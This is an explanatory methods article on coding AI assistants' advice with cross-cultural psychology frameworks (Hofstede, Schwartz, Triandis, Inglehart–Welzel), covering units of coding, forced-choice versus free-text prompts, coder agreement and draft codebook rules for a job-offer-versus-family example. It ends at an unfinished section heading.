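# Coding AI advice with cross-cultural psychology frameworks: Hofstede, Schwartz, Triandis and Inglehart–Welzel

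## The four frameworks and what coding advice with them involves

In the social sciences, coding means labelling passages of text according to written rules, so that researchers can count and compare what they find rather than rely on impressions. Social scientists have long coded interviews, newspaper articles and party manifestos, and some researchers now code the advice that AI assistants such as ChatGPT give. It is hard to advise anyone about a job, a marriage or an ageing parent without favouring some ways of living over others, and these researchers want to know which ones an assistant favours.

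Researchers often take their labels from cross-cultural psychology, the study of how values and habits of thought differ between societies. Four frameworks from that field and its neighbours are the obvious candidates: the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values, the types of individualism and collectivism that Harry Triandis developed at the University of Illinois, and the two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derive from the World Values Survey (WVS). All four summarise answers to survey questions. Nobody designed them for classifying advice, and most of the problems in this kind of study come from that mismatch.

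### Where the frameworks came from

Hofstede ran personnel research at IBM in the late 1960s. He and his colleagues asked employees about pay, working conditions, job security and relations with their bosses, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. One question was how important it is to have a job that family and friends respect. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls struggling for a long time to make sense of more than 100,000 questionnaires from subsidiaries in 40 countries by analyzing them person by person. The data made much more sense once he averaged the answers within each country and compared the averages. His 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* set out four dimensions. Later work with Michael Bond and Michael Minkov brought the number to six, with scores from 0 to 100 for 76 to 93 countries, depending on the dimension.

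Schwartz worked from individuals, asking them to rate values as guiding principles in their lives. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the resulting instruments. The first, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 57 abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents pick out their most and least important values, then rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The later Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) instead has short descriptions of people, such as a woman to whom it is important never to annoy anyone, and respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. They don't need an abstract idea of their own values. As the German research institute GESIS explains, researchers infer a respondent's values from the people she considers similar to herself.

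Schwartz sorts the answers into ten basic values, which he places in four broader groups. A refined version has nineteen values. He treats the values as a circular continuum, which researchers can divide as finely or coarsely as a study needs. Importantly for anyone coding advice, the items leave out context because Schwartz thinks basic values hold across situations, although he grants that a person's priorities at work or in the family may vary around her general ones.

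Hofstede had measured individualism and collectivism as a single dimension of nations. Triandis and his colleagues studied them in individuals and divided each into a "horizontal" form, which stresses equality between people, and a "vertical" form, which accepts rank, giving four types. In *Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of Individualism and Collectivism*, Singelis, Triandis and colleagues (1995) presented their statements to respondents as a new personality test. Respondents rated most statements from 1 ("never or definitely no") to 9 ("always or definitely yes"), so the same scale covered both frequency and agreement.

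Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, gave 27 such statements to 326 students at a South Korean university. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and found the same four types that earlier work had found in the United States. Many later researchers use the 16 statements that fitted best, four for each type. "Winning is everything" is one of the four for vertical individualism. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave the same 16 statements to 2,058 American adults but used a five-point agreement scale instead of the original nine-point scale.

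Of the four frameworks, the Inglehart–Welzel axes rest on by far the broadest data. *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart) dates the project to the European Values Surveys of 1981. By 2010, according to Inglehart and Welzel's *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), the World Values Survey had questioned representative national samples in 97 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population. In a factor analysis of the 43 societies surveyed around 1990, two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the second from survival to self-expression values.

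Ten questions now determine a country's position on both axes. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints them in the form that Tao, Viberg and colleagues put to AI models. Respondents rate their happiness from 1 to 4 and the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. They also say whether most people can be trusted, whether they have signed a petition, and which qualities children should learn at home, from a list that includes independence and obedience.

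None of the ten is about what a grown daughter owes her parents, and the framework's descriptions differ on which axis that topic belongs to. Inglehart and Welzel's *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) lists the importance of parent–child ties under traditional values, on the first axis. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) links the second axis to how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives.

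| Framework | Number of categories | Level | Original response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede | 6 dimensions (4 in 1980) | Country | Mostly five-point scales |
| Schwartz | 10 basic values in 4 groups; 19 in the refined version | Person | −1 to 7 for importance (Schwartz Value Survey); six points of "like me" (PVQ) |
| Triandis | 4 types | Person | Nine points, from "never or definitely no" to "always or definitely yes" |
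| Inglehart–Welzel | 2 axes | Country | Ten questions in mixed formats: ratings, yes-or-no choices, picks from a list |

"Level" here means whether researchers found the construct by comparing national averages or individuals' answers. Hofstede built his dimensions from questions whose national averages correlate, and he warns that the same questions usually do not correlate across individuals and may even correlate in the opposite direction. Calling a country individualist therefore describes a pattern among national averages. Inferring an individual citizen's character from that pattern is what sociologists call the ecological fallacy. Even specialists often make this mistake. Hofstede cites a review of 180 studies that used his framework, at least 100 of which had applied the country dimensions to individuals.

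Inglehart and Welzel accept the warning but reject some critics' stronger conclusion that nobody should average attitudes at all. They argue that averaging opinions is no less legitimate than averaging incomes to get a national figure, as economists do. But researchers cannot assume that a relationship found at one level holds at the other. An assistant's reply belongs to neither level, since it is neither a national average nor a person's account of herself. Anyone who uses a country-level construct to code a reply first has to work out what it would mean for a single piece of writing to be, say, high in power distance (Hofstede's term for the acceptance of unequal power).

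### The vocabulary of coding

A construct is what a measure is meant to capture, such as individualism. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. Hofstede says that culture itself is a construct that scholars defined into existence because it helps them predict other things.

A dimension is a construct in the form of a scale, and its two ends are called poles. Hofstede's individualism dimension has an individualist pole and a collectivist pole, so a passage that moves towards one moves away from the other. The Triandis types can occur together. Triandis and Gelfand treat individualism and collectivism as independent, so a person can score high on both, and Singelis and colleagues assume that people draw on all four types at different times. A coder who marks a passage for one type can therefore also mark it for others. Schwartz's values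 fall between these two cases because each is a separate category, but pursuing one value tends to get in the way of pursuing those on the opposite side of the circle.

The codebook is the set of written rules a coder uses to decide which label to give a piece of text. A usable entry has a definition, examples and exclusions. For a simple label like "money", the definition might be any advice to spend, save or pay, with "set aside three months' rent" as an example and "it pays to be patient" as an exclusion. Entries for labels such as "tradition" or "self-expression" need the same parts but are much harder to write.

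The coder is the person or model that applies these rules. MacQueen, McLellan-Lemal and Kay, writing on how teams develop codebooks, generally use several coders. Sometimes they do so because there is too much text for one coder. They also do so because a team can check how far its members agree only if more than one of them has labelled the same text.

The remaining choice is the unit of coding, the stretch of text that receives one label. It can be a sentence, a reason or a whole response. In an invented example, a 26-year-old woman has a job offer in another city, and her parents want her home to run the family shop. She asks an AI assistant what to do, and it replies: "It's your life, and you should take the job. Call your parents first, explain your reasons, and agree on how you will help them, perhaps by paying for part-time staff. If it isn't working after a year, you can go home."

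A coder who labels each sentence gives the reply in the shop example three labels. If she labels the whole response, she gives it one, and she needs a rule for sentences that support different labels. If she labels reasons, she may find only one, because "It's your life" is arguably the only reason the assistant offers and nearly everything after it is instruction. The choice of unit can therefore change the results for the same reply of about 45 words, even before she applies a psychological framework.

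### From survey answers to advice

Researchers can also give the assistant the survey itself. Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten WVS questions, told them to answer as an average human being, and plotted the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map. GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues caution against assuming that a model's survey answers predict what it does in everyday conversations, which is a reason to code its advice directly.

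Some evidence supports that caution. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave a ChatGPT model from March 2023 the PVQ at the end of short conversations about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. Although these topics had nothing to do with values, the scores on all ten values shifted significantly with the topic. They conclude that a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of the values it would express elsewhere. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But whatever the size of the effect, the way to find out what values people meet in an assistant's advice is to look at the advice.

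Coding advice with these frameworks means giving up much of what makes a survey score interpretable. In a survey, every respondent gets the same questions, and the researcher averages one person's answers, or one nation's, to get a score. Singelis and colleagues note that errors of measurement tend to average out over a large number of people, so individual misreadings matter less in a large sample.

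A text code is a coder's judgement of what a passage expresses. The coder makes a new judgement for each passage, and two coders can judge the same passage differently. Survey researchers also interpret questionnaire answers, which Hofstede says should not always be taken literally, but they do most of their interpreting once, when they decide which questions belong together. After that, the arithmetic is the same for everybody.

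Advice also differs from survey data in that it can leave values out. A PVQ respondent rates every value, including those she cares little about, so Schwartz can work out her priorities by comparing her ratings. A writer mentions whatever the topic brings up. If an assistant's reply about a job offer doesn't mention religion, the coder learns nothing about the importance of God, which a WVS interviewer would record as a number from 1 to 10. A label that never appears in a set of replies is therefore not equivalent to a low survey score, since the questions may not have called for it.

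Triandis and Gelfand ran a test very similar to coding advice. They collected 50 everyday situations from student life and had graduate students write four possible answers to each, one for each type of individualism and collectivism. For the choice of new clothes, the answers included the style that best suits your unique personality (horizontal individualism) and the one your parents recommend (vertical collectivism). Eight judges who knew the definitions then labelled the answers without being told the intended type. The researchers kept the 36 situations whose answers at least seven of the judges found unambiguous.

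The researchers then gave 127 Illinois undergraduates both the 36 situations and the usual agreement statements. Scores on the two measures correlated at .51 for vertical individualism, .41 for horizontal collectivism, .29 for vertical collectivism and .11 for horizontal individualism. Triandis and Gelfand read this as generally good support for their constructs, and suggest that the .11 arose because nearly all American students score high on horizontal individualism, which leaves little variation to correlate. That may well be right, but even a correlation of .51 means that the two measures shared only about a quarter of their variance, although they used the same people, the same definitions and answers written to fit the constructs. An assistant's replies aren't written to fit them, and a researcher who discarded the ambiguous replies, as Triandis and Gelfand could with their situations,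 would no longer be describing the advice that people actually get.

Advice is also unusual because the person giving it recommends what somebody else should do. Singelis and colleagues found a related ambiguity in survey items such as "Children should live at home with their parents until they get married." A respondent can read that as a statement about social policy or about her own attitude, and her answer will depend on which. Advice adds a third reading, which is what this particular person should do now. Someone who would never leave her own parents can sincerely tell a friend to leave hers for a job, because she thinks the decision is the friend's or because she has listened to what the friend wants. A code for the recommendation doesn't record her own attitude or her reasons unless the codebook has a place for them.

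Finally, advice answers a stated problem. In the shop example, the user brought up the parents, the shop and the other city, and almost any sensible reply would mention them, so a coder who counted references to family would mostly be measuring the question. The user's circumstances also affect the recommendation. If she had written that her father was recovering from a stroke, or that the job didn't interest her much, an adviser with exactly the same values might have told her to go home. Schwartz deliberately keeps circumstances out of his items, but an adviser has to take them into account. A coder therefore cannot tell from one reply how much of "take the job" came from the model's usual leanings and how much from what the woman told it.

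## Choosing what to code in an advice response

In the shop example, the assistant told the woman to take the job, gave her a reason and explained how to leave on good terms. Before choosing a framework, a researcher has to decide which of these parts to label, how much text each label covers and how to prompt the assistant.

### Action, reasons and manner

It helps to separate three layers of advice: the action the adviser recommends, the reasons the adviser gives for it, and the manner, which is how much of the decision the adviser leaves to the other person. The adviser can give a directive ("take the job"), give conditional advice ("take it if your parents can find staff") or hand the choice back ("only you can decide this").

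The layers can point to different poles. In the shop reply, the main action looks individualist because the woman would be putting her career before her parents' wishes, and "It's your life" is an individualist reason. But two other actions, phoning the parents first and agreeing on how to help them, lean collectivist. The manner is directive, which is odd given that the reason treats the decision as hers.

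Small edits to the advice can pair either action with a different kind of reason. "Take the job, because your salary could keep the shop open" recommends the same action but gives a collectivist reason. "Go home, because you'd enjoy being your own boss" recommends the opposite action for an individualist reason. A coder who records only the action would misread the values behind both.

Real replies also vary by layer. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions from an English-language advice forum to eight models. The models wrote some replies in another language, such as Korean, and then translated them into English. They wrote others directly in English, in the persona of a "native speaker" of that language. The persona replies had more words of affiliation and a more positive tone, but GPT-4o, acting as coder, rated them as less attentive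 to people's feelings, so a count of warm words would have been misleading. The models also chose confrontation somewhat more often as personas (32.3% against 28.8%), but they did so on a separate multiple-choice question, so the percentages don't show what a coder would have found in the replies.

For manner, van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, offers something close to a ready-made code. He compared replies from four low-cost models with the top-voted human comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit relationship forum. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters but were much less likely to tell anyone to leave. His scale has four levels:

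- explicit permission to act ("you can leave")
- conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving")
- affirmation of what the person deserves ("you deserve better")
- sympathy ("that sounds really hard")

Language from the first two levels was about five times as common as language from the other levels in the human comments, but about a quarter as common in the models' replies.

Van Nuenen stresses that the forum's voters reward bluntness, so this isn't a comparison with human advice in general. The scale also mixes layers, because "you deserve better" is arguably a reason for leaving. He applied the scale using word lists. Two people checked some of his other word-list measures on 50 pairs of replies. They nearly always agreed on which reply was more certain, for example, but only after excluding pairs where either of them saw no clear difference, which left 25 pairs for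 certainty. They didn't check the permission scale, so anyone borrowing it should test it first.

### How Americans, Chinese and Indians give advice

The best evidence for coding manner separately comes from three studies published in 2026, in which a team of psychologists compared how people give advice in the United States, China and India.

In the first study, 60 people from each country considered two friends, each with a dilemma. One had seen her cousin's husband having an affair and wondered whether to tell the cousin. The other disliked her job and had an offer from a less prestigious institution. Participants wrote down exactly what they thought someone should say to each friend.

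Two coders, who knew neither the writers' nationality nor the hypotheses, labelled every answer. They first recorded whether it contained advice and whether it contained emotional support, and an answer could have both. They then gave the advice exactly one of three styles:

- Autonomous advice suggests an action but leaves the decision with the friend ("If I were you, I would tell her, but it is your choice").
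- Contingent advice gives different recommendations for different circumstances, for example to tell the cousin if she already knows and otherwise keep quiet.
- Direct advice is a plain instruction ("You must tell her immediately").

The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of .88 for the style of advice about the affair and .82 for the job, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

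Nearly everyone gave advice, but the styles differed a lot between groups. Americans used the autonomous style more than either other group, by at least 36 percentage points. Chinese participants led in contingent advice by at least 33 points, and Indian participants led in direct advice by at least 47. Emotional support appeared in 31% of American answers, 17% of Indian answers and 9% of Chinese answers. The team translated the Chinese answers into English to hide their origin from the coders, but the Indian participants had written in English, which was not their native language, and their phrasing may have revealed where some of them were from.

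In the second study, 623 people (208 Americans, 211 Chinese and 204 Indians) read three pieces of advice about the affair, one in each style, and chose the one they would prefer to give. Each group favoured the style that its compatriots had produced in the first study. The researchers say that all three versions recommended telling the cousin. But the contingent version first suggested finding out indirectly whether the cousin would want to know, which is arguably a different action. Manner and action are hard to separate completely, even in examples written for a study.

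The study also measured individualism and collectivism, using a 21-item questionnaire on how closely participants identify with their families. On its five-point scale the Chinese averaged 3.57, the Indians 3.56 and the Americans 2.81. The Chinese and Indians therefore differed in the kind of advice they preferred despite having nearly identical collectivism scores. The researchers attribute the Chinese preference to dialectical thinking, a tolerance for contradiction. Chinese participants scored higher on it than Americans (4.30 against 4.01 out of 7), and those with higher scores cared more about offering the friend many options, which in turn predicted a preference for contingent advice. The researchers couldn't extend this comparison to India because the Indian answers to the dialectical items weren't consistent enough to form a scale.

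Americans were less family-oriented than people in the other two countries and more inclined towards autonomous advice. But among Americans, the more family-oriented cared more about the friend's self-esteem, and through that they leaned slightly towards autonomous advice. Hofstede warned against assuming that a relationship between countries also holds between individuals, and here the two ran in opposite directions.

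The third study looked for the same styles in 120 children's storybooks, about 40 from each country. Coders identified each book's central problem and labelled every piece of advice about it. The advice was mostly autonomous in American books, contingent in Chinese books and direct in Indian books, the same pattern as in the first study. This is weaker evidence than the first study because the coders could not be completely blind to where a book came from.

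I think any codebook limited to individualism and collectivism would miss most of an advice response. For example, "You must tell her immediately" contains neither an individualist nor a collectivist consideration.

A coder would have had to leave such answers unlabelled or guess, and would have expected Chinese and Indian advice to look alike. An earlier two-way scheme had a similar problem. *Advice to Advice Givers Revised* (Wang, 2019) distinguished only direct from indirect advice and so put Chinese and Americans together, although it noted that they were indirect in different ways.

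Studies disagree on which of the two Asian countries is more collectivist. Hofstede scores India as less individualist than China (24 against 43, with the United States at 60), and the family questionnaire found no difference. *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation* reports the opposite order to Hofstede's, with Chinese participants more collectivist than Indians on several measures, but it used two convenience samples.

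### Units and labels

The psychologists used two different units when coding advice into their three styles. In the first study, they gave all the advice in an answer one label. For the storybooks, they labeled each piece of advice separately, so a single book could have six autonomous pieces and seven contingent ones. Both choices were sensible, because a short note to a friend usually contains one recommendation, while a story has several characters giving advice.

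An assistant's reply can express several cultural values. Labelling the whole reply matches what the user receives and counts each reply once. But a single label hides the mixture, and coders will disagree about which part of the reply should decide it.

Software can easily split a response into sentences, but the sentences depend on each other for meaning. In one of the storybooks, a monkey and a mouse give a lion with toothache two suggestions, to clean the teeth and to pull one out. The coders treated this as direct advice because pulling the tooth was the next step if cleaning failed. Someone who saw the sentences separately could easily have taken them for alternatives. In the shop example, "If it isn't working after a year, you can go home" looks like conditional advice on its own, but in context it is a fallback attached to a firm recommendation.

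Coding each sentence separately would also give long-winded models more weight than terse ones and inflate the sample, because 30 sentences from one reply are not 30 independent observations. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with repeated answers to one question in *GYROval*, a test of models on the Inglehart–Welzel axes. Treating those answers as independent would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

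Reasons are the unit closest to values, but coders have to agree where one reason ends and the next begins, and some replies contain hardly any reasons. For most studies, the best compromise is probably to code the whole response as one unit, with separate fields for the main action, each reason and the manner.

The researcher also has to decide whether a field can hold more than one label. The psychologists allowed one style per answer because they thought it implausible that anyone would give autonomous and direct advice together. The first sentence of the shop reply arguably combines them: "It's your life, and you should take the job." A codebook with exclusive labels therefore needs a rule for such cases, for example that an explicit "you should" outranks a general remark about freedom.

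Exclusions can prevent some of the overlap between codes. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) limits "Advice" to actions that people can carry out independently and codes encouragement to seek help from a therapist or doctor as "Referral". Its examples of "Advice" include communicating openly with your healthcare provider, which helps clarify the boundary because the person already has a provider and isn't being told to find one.

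For reasons and values, multiple labels are usually better, since a reply can appeal to both career and family. But a presence code, which records only that a value came up, isn't enough. It would score "You don't owe your parents the shop" and "You owe your parents a great deal" identically, because both mention family obligation. A for-or-against code records whether the reply treats the obligation as a reason to act on, rejects it or merely mentions it. This takes more judgement, so agreement between coders will probably be lower.

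### Forced choice or free text

Researchers can avoid much of this work with a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of the given options. Each item then yields exactly one pole, but researchers lose everything else in the reply. If the assistant in the shop example could answer only "take the job" or "go home", its reply would leave out the call to the parents and the part-time staff.

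A forced choice can also make a model seem to have a preference when it has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy, but also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. When only two options are available, the same answer can reflect a strong preference, a slight one, indifference or uncertainty.

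*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) offers contrary evidence. In its tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely moved the results by more than five percentage points, and models that did commit split much as they had when forced to choose. The two findings are compatible, because a model might commit in only a fifth of cases and still favour the same pole when it does. Forced choice may therefore be adequate for showing which way a model leans when it does commit, but it cannot show how often people asking for advice would encounter that leaning.

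*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested four levels of constraint with the ten WVS questions and Hofstede's 24-item survey. Five models answered as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. In the two closed formats, they picked from the survey's options, in the original or the reversed order. In the two open formats, they commented on a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and GPT-4o converted each comment into a survey answer. The table shows how closely the answers to English prompts matched each country's real WVS answers, averaged over the five models, with partial credit for near misses.

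| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 69% | 73% | 59% |
| Options in reverse order | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Open, "Take a clear stance" | 60% | 78% | 69% |
| Open, "Feel free to express yourself" | 72% | 72% | 67% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match national cultures better when researchers constrain the models less. This is often true for individual models. An open format scored highest in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, and the original format in only two. The averages are more mixed. The open formats clearly helped for the United States, but telling models to take a clear stance produced the worst result for Germany.

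The rest of the evidence is less reliable. In the published results for Bengali prompts, all five models' scores for three of the four formats are identical to their English scores for the neighbouring format, which looks like a copying error. On Hofstede's dimensions, only three of 100 correlations with the real country scores were statistically significant. All three came from the open formats, but chance alone would be expected to produce at least that many. The experiment does establish that format matters, since GPT-4o's match with Bangladesh fell from 85% to 62% when the researchers just reversed the options.

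Open answers also need to be coded. Kabir and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's conversions by hand and put its accuracy at 95.7%. The disagreements were mostly about God, abortion and homosexuality, where the human reviewers found it hard to turn a hedged answer into a number from 1 to 10. GPT-4o readily gave one anyway. A model coder that always gives a number may hide the ambiguity that the researcher wanted free text to preserve.

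### Balanced responses and the midpoint

Open-ended prompts can produce many balanced responses, which commit to neither pole. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found an early example using *CDEval*, their set of 2,953 two-option questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. They took 60 questions, ten from each of the six dimensions, removed the options and read GPT-4's free answers. Five-sixths of the answers, or about 50, presented both sides without a preference. Didenko and colleagues report this as "five out of six" answers, which could be mistaken for a sample of six.

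When given the options, the same model had seemed quite decided. On average, it favoured the long-term option with a likelihood of 0.77 and the high power distance option with a likelihood of only 0.24. These results are old, so it isn't safe to assume that current assistants are balanced five times out of six. The questions also invited discussion by asking which of two things matters more in general. Someone who has to answer a job offer by Friday is more likely to get a recommendation. But the check shows that a model that mostly takes no side when it writes freely can still produce a clear cultural profile when given options.

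Wang and colleagues scored neutral or unclear replies as 0.5 in their forced-choice test, which hardly mattered because there were few of them. In free text, giving balanced replies the middle score would group many replies that have little in common, as three invented answers to the woman in the shop example show.

| Reply | Individualist value | Collectivist value | Recommendation | Single scale |
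|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your career matters and so do your parents. There is no right answer." | Present | Present | None | Midpoint |
| "Take the job for a year for your own sake, then go home for your parents'." | Present | Present | Go, then return | Midpoint |
| "Ask the employer when you have to decide." | Absent | Absent | None on going or staying | Midpoint |

The first reply is balanced, the second acts on both values, and the third expresses neither. If a coder scores each value as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then subtracts one score from the other, a reply with both values (1 − 1) and a reply with neither (0 − 0) both get zero. Recording each value separately, along with whether the reply commits to a course of action, distinguishes all three replies. Averaging scores across replies causes the same problem. Didenko and colleagues note that two Russian models in their earlier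 work chose individualist options in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others, so a mean would have made them look moderate.

Refusals also need a code, but it should be narrow, because an answer can be unclassifiable without being a refusal. Kabir and colleagues could not classify 5 to 7% of the open answers given as a German or an American. Some were statements that an AI has no opinions. Others were statements that abortion should be left to the individual woman, which clearly express a value but can't be placed on a scale of how justifiable abortion is.

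Conditional advice should not be coded as balanced either. "Take the job if your parents can afford staff, and otherwise ask for a later start" gives a definite answer in each case. It closely resembles the contingent style that Chinese participants preferred, and a coder who marked it "balanced" would record a distinctive way of giving advice as taking no position.

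## Writing a codebook from Hofstede's dimensions

Hofstede's dimensions appeal to researchers who code AI advice partly because they can compare their findings with existing scores for most large countries. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) summarises the six dimensions in roughly this way.

| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Individualism | People prefer a loose society in which they look after only themselves and their immediate families |
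| Power distance | Less powerful people accept and expect unequal power |
| Masculinity | Society prefers achievement, heroism, assertiveness and material rewards |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel uncomfortable in uncertain or ambiguous situations |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future |
| Indulgence | Society lets people freely satisfy their desire to enjoy life and have fun |

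Recent studies often call masculinity "motivation towards achievement and success", or MAS.

### How a country gets its score

Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM), has four questions for each dimension. For individualism, respondents imagine an ideal job and rate four features of it from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). The researcher averages each answer within a country. With the weights that Gerlach and Eriksson list, the score is:

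Individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

Each m is a country's average answer to the question with that number. C is a constant that shifts every country's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Here are invented averages for two countries:

| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 01: time for your personal or home life | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 04: security of employment | 2.4 | 1.8 |
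| 06: interesting work | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 09: a job respected by your family and friends | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Country A gets 35 × 0.6 + 35 × 1.2 = 63, plus C. Country B gets 35 × (−0.1) + 35 × 0.5 = 14, plus C. Lower ratings mean greater importance, so A scores 49 points higher on individualism because its people rate free time and interesting work as more important, relative to security and a respected job, than B's people do.

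A coder can't repeat this arithmetic on a reply. The formula subtracts one number from another, and a reply that praises interesting work without mentioning what the family thinks of the job provides only one of them.

The questions are also about work. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), the power distance questions ask about having a boss you can respect, being consulted by your boss, subordinates who are afraid to contradict their boss, and organisations in which someone has two bosses. The only example from outside the workplace is students and their teacher. Coding whether a daughter should obey her parents therefore extends the construct from work to families, which may be reasonable, but the survey doesn't show that it is.

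Sometimes a survey item even belongs to the opposite pole from the one coders would expect. In question 01, time for home life counts towards individualism, but most coders would probably call the advice "turn the job down so that you have more time at home with your parents" collectivist.

The current questions also work badly as scales. Gerlach and Eriksson used three of the six scales in a survey of 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together. (Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders, is a different statistic.) Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Across countries, alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, so the power distance answers tended to move in opposite directions. The survey's individualism scores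 correlated at only 0.23 with the official ones.

Hofstede's original scales, which used different questions, had much higher alphas: 0.77 for individualism and 0.84 for power distance. When other researchers found low alphas for an earlier revision, Hofstede blamed poorly matched samples and argued that the country scores were so well established that the scales had to be reliable. Still, turning the four current individualism questions into four codes would not give a coder a proven measure. It is better to start from the definition, write new rules and test them.

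### From countries to replies

Even a dimension that works well for countries may not exist among replies. In an invented example of the ecological fallacy, three people in one country rate job security and a respected job at 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1. Three people in another country rate them at 3 and 5, 4 and 4, and 5 and 3. The averages are 2 and 2 in the first country and 4 and 4 in the second, so the two ratings rise together across countries. But within each country, people who rate one higher rate the other lower. A researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that people who want security also want a respected job.

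Replies could follow either pattern or neither. An assistant might appeal to job security in some replies and to the family's good opinion in others, but rarely to both in the same reply. Combining the two codes into one collectivism score assumes that these appeals tend to occur together. A researcher can easily check this by coding them separately and seeing whether they appear in the same replies.

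Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* page tells researchers not to use the questionnaire to compare individuals or to study a single group, because a person's scores would mainly reflect her own personality. The scores are meaningful only when researchers compare samples that match in everything except culture. With AI advice, the closest researchers can come to this is to compare large sets of replies to the same questions, changing only the model, the language or the user's stated country. A coder can reasonably describe a single reply as individualist but can't give it a score on Hofstede's scale.

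### Draft rules for three dimensions

A first draft for individualism, power distance and uncertainty avoidance might look like this. Each code applies to a reason or instruction in the reply, and a reply can have several codes.

| Code | Definition | Include | Exclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Treats the user's own wishes or interests as a reason to act | Personal freedom, enjoyment of the work, own career | A career move for the family's sake | "It's your life" |
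| Collectivist | Treats duty or loyalty to a group as a reason to act | Supporting parents, protecting the family's name | Relatives who come up but carry no weight | "Your parents need you" |
| High power distance | Treats someone's rank as a reason to defer | Asking permission, not contradicting a parent or boss | Tact; trust in someone's expertise | "It's your father's decision" |
| Low power distance | Treats people of different rank as equals in the decision | Questioning a superior, negotiating terms | Ignoring someone for reasons unrelated to rank | "Tell your boss you disagree" |
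| High uncertainty avoidance | Treats not knowing the outcome as a reason against an option | Preferring the familiar, wanting firm rules | Specific known dangers; ordinary back-up plans | "Stay, because you can't know how the move will turn out" |
| Low uncertainty avoidance | Treats not knowing the outcome as acceptable or attractive | Going ahead without guarantees | Options that are merely new | "Nobody knows how it will go, and that's fine" |

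In the shop example, "It's your life" gets the individualist code. "Agree on how you will help them" gets the collectivist code, because the reply treats helping the parents as something the woman should do even if she leaves. Hofstede's definition doesn't settle the second code, because individualists look after themselves and their immediate families, and a 26-year-old's parents are arguably her immediate family. The draft rules count duty to parents as collectivist, and the codebook should say so, since a coder who relied on the definition alone could code the reply as individualist.

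"Explain your reasons, and agree" fits low power distance, because the woman negotiates with her parents instead of asking permission. "Call your parents first" alone would get no code, because it could be either deference or good manners.

Nothing is coded for uncertainty avoidance. The obvious candidate is "If it isn't working after a year, you can go home", but the rules exclude ordinary back-up plans. Without that exclusion, two coders could record opposite poles for the sentence, one reading it as caution and the other as willingness to experiment.

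The other three dimensions can't be coded from the reply either, which leaves four of Hofstede's six with nothing to code in an ordinary piece of advice. The reply doesn't mention salary, status or success, which a coder would need to score masculinity. The one-year trial is a deadline and has nothing to do with thrift or education, so it isn't evidence of long-term orientation. Nothing in the reply is about having fun, so indulgence can't be coded.

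Coders therefore need to decide whether a dimension applies to a passage before deciding which pole the passage supports. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) separated these steps in coding 281 statements from an online debating site. Four models first voted on whether each statement was relevant to each dimension, then scored the statement's agreement with the dimension from −2 to +2, with no zero.

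Four people independently scored a sample. On average, two scorers differed by 1.20 points on individualism, 1.18 on masculinity and 1.16 on power distance, but by only about 0.5 on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation. Negru and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scorers' different backgrounds and regard it as informative. Vague definitions may also have contributed. For example, they connect the statement "Unpaid internships should be banned" with power distance, but people might support it because they dislike hierarchy or because they think interns need to pay rent. Advice about families will mostly raise individualism and power distance, two of the three dimensions the scorers disagreed on most, so a codebook for it needs its most careful rules for those two.

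### Advice for 36 countries

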